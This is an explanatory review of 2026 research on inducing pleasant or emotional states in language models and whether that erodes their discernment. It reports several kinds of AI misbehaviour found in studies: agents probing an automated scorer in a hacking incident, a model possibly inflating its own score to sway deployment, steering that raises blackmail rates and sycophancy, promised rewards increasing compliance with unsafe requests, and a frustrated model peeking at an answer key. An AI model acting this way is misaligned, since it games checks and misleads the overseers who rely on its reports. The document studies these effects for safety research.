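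Turner's objection is weaker for language models, because they read about rewards before anyone trains them with one, so training could strengthen an aim they can already represent. Africa and Ting warn that a model might inflate its score even if the score had no effect on its reward. If it understands its situation, it might give itself high marks to influence whether people deploy it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026) judged that AI agents in a real hacking incident were mainly trying to understand how an automated scorer worked. Agents can therefore be strongly interested in a score and still behave flexibly and coordinate with each other. But these agents were still trying to secure a good score, so their behaviour can't show whether they would have stayed as flexible once they had it.

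## Do induced positive states make language models less discerning?

Researchers can put a language model into something like a good mood by showing it particular text or images, or by changing its internal activity as it writes. They can then test whether the model still tells good options from bad ones while it behaves as though things are going well. So far, models have mostly kept their test scores, but some of these methods have distorted their preferences or made them agree with people more. These experiments don't show that a model feels pleasure, and they don't test uniform reward directly, because neither method changes the model's training reward.

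### How do researchers measure a model's wellbeing?

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (April 2026) covers 56 models. It measures functional wellbeing, meaning how far a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the main method. The researchers gave a model the transcripts of two conversations, laid out as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". From many such choices they estimated an average score μ and a spread σ for each conversation. In statistical models of this type,

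chance of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. If two conversations score 1.3 and 0.7, each with a spread of 0.5, the value in brackets is 0.6/0.71, or about 0.85. The model should then choose the first conversation about 80% of the time.

The researchers also asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7 and gave them a tool for ending a conversation. The ratings and the choices had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models, and they agreed more closely in larger ones. Models tended to end the conversations that scored badly, some much more strongly than others.

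These measures may not track anything like a mood. Williams points out that a model could have learned which topics are inappropriate, which alone could make it end a conversation and then report being sad about it. In an interview with Gioino (2026) in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo also thinks it is unclear whether a model is expressing feelings or playing a character who has them.

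In every family of models tested, the smaller version was happier than the larger one. Richard Ren, one of the researchers, told Gioino that larger models may notice rudeness more and distinguish more finely between good and bad experiences. If he is right, the more discerning models are less happy. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways, so this doesn't show that happiness makes a model less discerning.

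### What do euphorics do to a model?

Euphorics are inputs that researchers optimise to raise a model's functional wellbeing. Some are texts, such as a description of sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. Others are images that look like coloured static to a person. To make these images, the researchers start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to make the model more likely to prefer the image.

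*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the research, reports that for one large Qwen model, an image's score rose from about −2 to 4.5 over 500 rounds of adjustment, passing that of the best natural image after about 75 rounds. Although the researchers optimised only the model's choices, its happiness ratings also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and its writing became more cheerful.

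The Center for AI Safety says that euphorics don't hurt capabilities. According to the walkthrough, the researchers found no meaningful drop on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions. A general loss of discrimination would probably have lowered these scores, since a model can't do well on a multiple-choice test without telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the rules of these tests don't change halfway through, so they provide little evidence about flexibility.

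Euphorics also raised a model's score on the AI Wellbeing Index, the share of conversations that are not clearly bad for it, from 79.3% to 96.3%. The index could rise this way whether or not the gaps between scores shrank. In the published scores, a user sharing good news rates 2.30 and an attempt to trick the model into breaking its rules rates −1.63. Adding 2 to both makes them positive, at 4.30 and 0.37, and keeps them equally far apart. Halving both and then adding 1 also makes them positive, at 2.15 and 0.19, but halves the gap. The first change would resemble David Pearce's graded bliss, while the second would move the model towards uniform bliss. Researchers would need to compare the spread of scores with and without the euphoric to tell which had happened.

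### Can a model keep its skills and have distorted priorities?

The models' preferences changed much more than their test scores. When the researchers mixed images with 644 text descriptions, models ranked the euphoric images above 97–100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured". Models also chose a euphoric text over saving a human life, in settings that the Center for AI Safety calls contrived.

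These results are compatible with normal test scores because the euphoric was in the background during the capability tests and couldn't be chosen as an answer, whereas it was one of the options in the preference tests. A model could greatly overvalue that option and still rank the others sensibly, like a person who would give up anything for a drug but still knows that a cure for cancer matters more than a free coffee.

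The preference for static over a cure for cancer is also less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had adjusted the image to win comparisons. Researchers have long known how to make tiny changes to a picture that cause a network to misidentify it. Euphorics may exploit a similar weakness, but they also changed mood ratings and writing, so they seem to affect more than the choice itself. An image made for one model had little or no effect on others.

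In another experiment, models chose between four options that looked the same. One led to euphoric images, and the others led to pleasant natural images, less pleasant ones, or images designed to be unpleasant. Each model had to try every option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

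Gioino describes this as a sign of addiction, but it is also evidence of discrimination, because the models had to learn which option led to which images. Like Olds's rats, they had one easy action that brought more reward than the rest. If the researchers had secretly swapped the options after 50 rounds, the experiment would also have tested reversal learning.

Models also became more willing to carry out unsafe requests when the researchers promised them euphoric images. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the effect was usually no more than 10 percentage points and mostly below 5. A model that breaks a rule for a reward may still recognise the rule, so this is better evidence that the models' priorities changed than that they failed to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

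### What happens when researchers strengthen an emotion inside a model?

Steering changes a model's internal activity directly rather than through its input. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and recorded its activity as it processed them. They averaged the activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave them a direction in the network's activity for each emotion, which they could strengthen or weaken.

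The model then chose between pairs of activities, and each activity was given an Elo score based on those choices, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, while strengthening the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

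Under the usual Elo formula, if the model had no preference between two activities, the 212-point boost from adding bliss to one would make the model choose it about 77% of the time. The same boost would raise the fraud's rating only from 583 to 795, so the model would still prefer formatting data about 97% of the time, compared with 99% before. Bliss at this strength could therefore decide close choices without removing strong preferences.

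If steering raised every activity's score by 212 points, the ranking wouldn't change. Steering distorts the ranking because it adds bliss to only some options.

The emotion directions also affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter people whether or not they are right. Williams reports that strengthening "loving" made the model more sycophantic. This suggests a loss of discernment, because a model that praises every poem gives the writer no information about which ones are good.

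However, a lower rate of sycophancy doesn't always mean better judgement. A more critical model might reject true claims along with false ones, just as the sceptical viewer accuses more honest people as well as more liars. Researchers therefore need to count how often a model wrongly disagrees as well as how often it wrongly agrees.

Positive emotions didn't make every kind of behaviour worse. Williams notes that strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made the model less likely to resort to blackmail in a test. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, so the effect clearly depends on more than whether an emotion is pleasant.

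### Does excitement matter more than pleasantness?

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm they are). Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a direction for each in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models. They measured sycophancy by how often a model's answer to an opinion question matched the view the user had just stated.

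Arousal had the steadier effect. On political questions, Llama matched the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% with lower arousal and 84% with higher arousal. On questions about language research, lower arousal reduced the figure from 97% to 84%. On philosophical questions, the figure moved in the same directions but only slightly, from 69% to 65% with lower arousal and to 71% with higher arousal.

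Changing valence had less consistent effects than changing arousal. On the political questions, making the model's state less pleasant reduced sycophancy from 78% to 47%, a larger effect than arousal had. But on the questions about language research, sycophancy fell to 91% when the researchers lowered valence and to 85% when they raised it. So a more pleasant state doesn't always make a model more agreeable. In people, too, lively good moods have affected creativity more than calm ones.

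Opinion questions often have no agreed answer, so they can't show whether a model is getting worse at recognising the truth. Sun and colleagues' refusal tests are more useful, because a discerning model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Without steering, Llama refused 87% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless requests that can sound dangerous, a difference of 67 percentage points.

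At the lowest arousal tested, the model refused 86% of the harmless requests, so its refusal rate for harmful requests could have been at most 14 points higher. At the highest arousal, it refused 5% of the harmful requests, so the gap could have been at most 5 points. Strong steering in either direction therefore left the model much less able to treat the two kinds of request differently. But between 29% and 71% of its answers at these extremes were abnormal, so part of the loss may have come from a general breakdown.

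Milder steering left other abilities mostly intact. Accuracy in mathematics stayed within 1% of normal at strengths up to 0.10, and instruction following stayed within 2% at strengths up to 0.20. But most of the sycophancy figures were measured at a strength of 0.30, so these checks don't rule out wider damage at that level.

Sun and colleagues suggest that steering works partly by making certain words more likely. Llama often began a refusal with "I can't" and a helpful answer with "Here". When the researchers stopped the model from updating the probabilities of 21 such words as it wrote, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26%. Doing the same with 21 random words had no effect. A steered model might therefore still recognise that a request is harmful but be more likely to start its answer with a word that leads to compliance.

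### Could a sense of success make a model less careful?

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, began with a training reward instead of emotional stories. They trained a small model to navigate a maze in which one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty, and compared its internal activity after good and bad outcomes to get a direction in that activity. The same direction existed in models that had never seen the maze, and it tracked success on unrelated tasks such as mathematics.

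Williams reports that steering a model towards "success" made it more confident in its answers and more likely to comply with requests. Steering it towards "failure" lowered its confidence and could trap it in loops where it kept interrupting sound reasoning to correct mistakes it hadn't made.

Confidence matters for discernment if a model uses it to decide when to check its work. Suppose a model rechecks any answer with a confidence below 70%, and is usually 80% confident when right and 60% when wrong. If steering adds 15 points to both, making them 95% and 75%, the right answers still have higher confidence, but the model no longer rechecks the wrong ones. It could avoid this by raising its threshold to 85%, just as a learner can adapt to higher rewards by subtracting the average reward.

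### Do encouragement and warmth make models less accurate?

People often encourage a model through ordinary prompts, without special images or access to its network. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added joyful or encouraging phrases to questions for GPT-4o mini, and its accuracy on factual questions rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

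They also asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, and had the same model judge whether the emotional phrases had made the feedback more positive. A score of 0.5 meant no difference. Encouragement written by a language model scored between 0.61 and 0.73, but encouragement written by people scored 0.39 for poems and 0.48 for mathematics.

Patel and colleagues conclude that positive prompts increase sycophancy, but the results for human encouragement don't fully support this. More positive feedback can also be accurate if the work is good. The same model wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, and the study included no tests of statistical significance.

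Training a model to be warm may do clearer harm. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way became less accurate. One possible reason is that correcting someone can seem unkind, so training that favours warm answers may also favour agreement. Unlike steering or a euphoric image, this training permanently changes the model. But it teaches a way of talking to people, which a model could learn without being in any lasting positive state.

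### What would a proper test measure?

Jhaveri and colleagues point out that safety tests usually begin with a fresh conversation, so they examine a model in only one state. They recommend also testing models after histories of success and failure. When they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, the model showed more frustration and became more likely to break rules, including by looking at an answer key. Because negative states can also impair behaviour, researchers should compare a positive state with a neutral one, not just with a negative one.

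The state would also have to last. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that Claude's emotions persist as continuous activity in the network, although the model can attend to emotional text from earlier in a conversation. Researchers could keep a euphoric image in the model's context throughout a long session and regularly check its ratings and writing. For the neutral condition, they could use an equally strange image optimised to have no effect on the model's preferences.

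The task could use two unfamiliar symbols, one of which means that a request needs approval. The model would learn the rule from feedback, and after 50 trials the researchers would swap the symbols' meanings without warning. Errors before the swap would measure discrimination, and the number of trials the model needed to learn the new rule would measure flexibility. If the model made more errors with the euphoric in view, the researchers could remove it and test again. A quick recovery would suggest that the euphoric had affected the model's performance but not its underlying ability.

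Experimenters could show the model the euphoric in half of the sessions whatever it did, and in the other half only when it chose to see it. The first arrangement would be closer to uniform bliss, and the second to a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain. If the model were slow to adapt only in the second, the cause would probably be that the euphoric competed with its other options, rather than the positive state itself.
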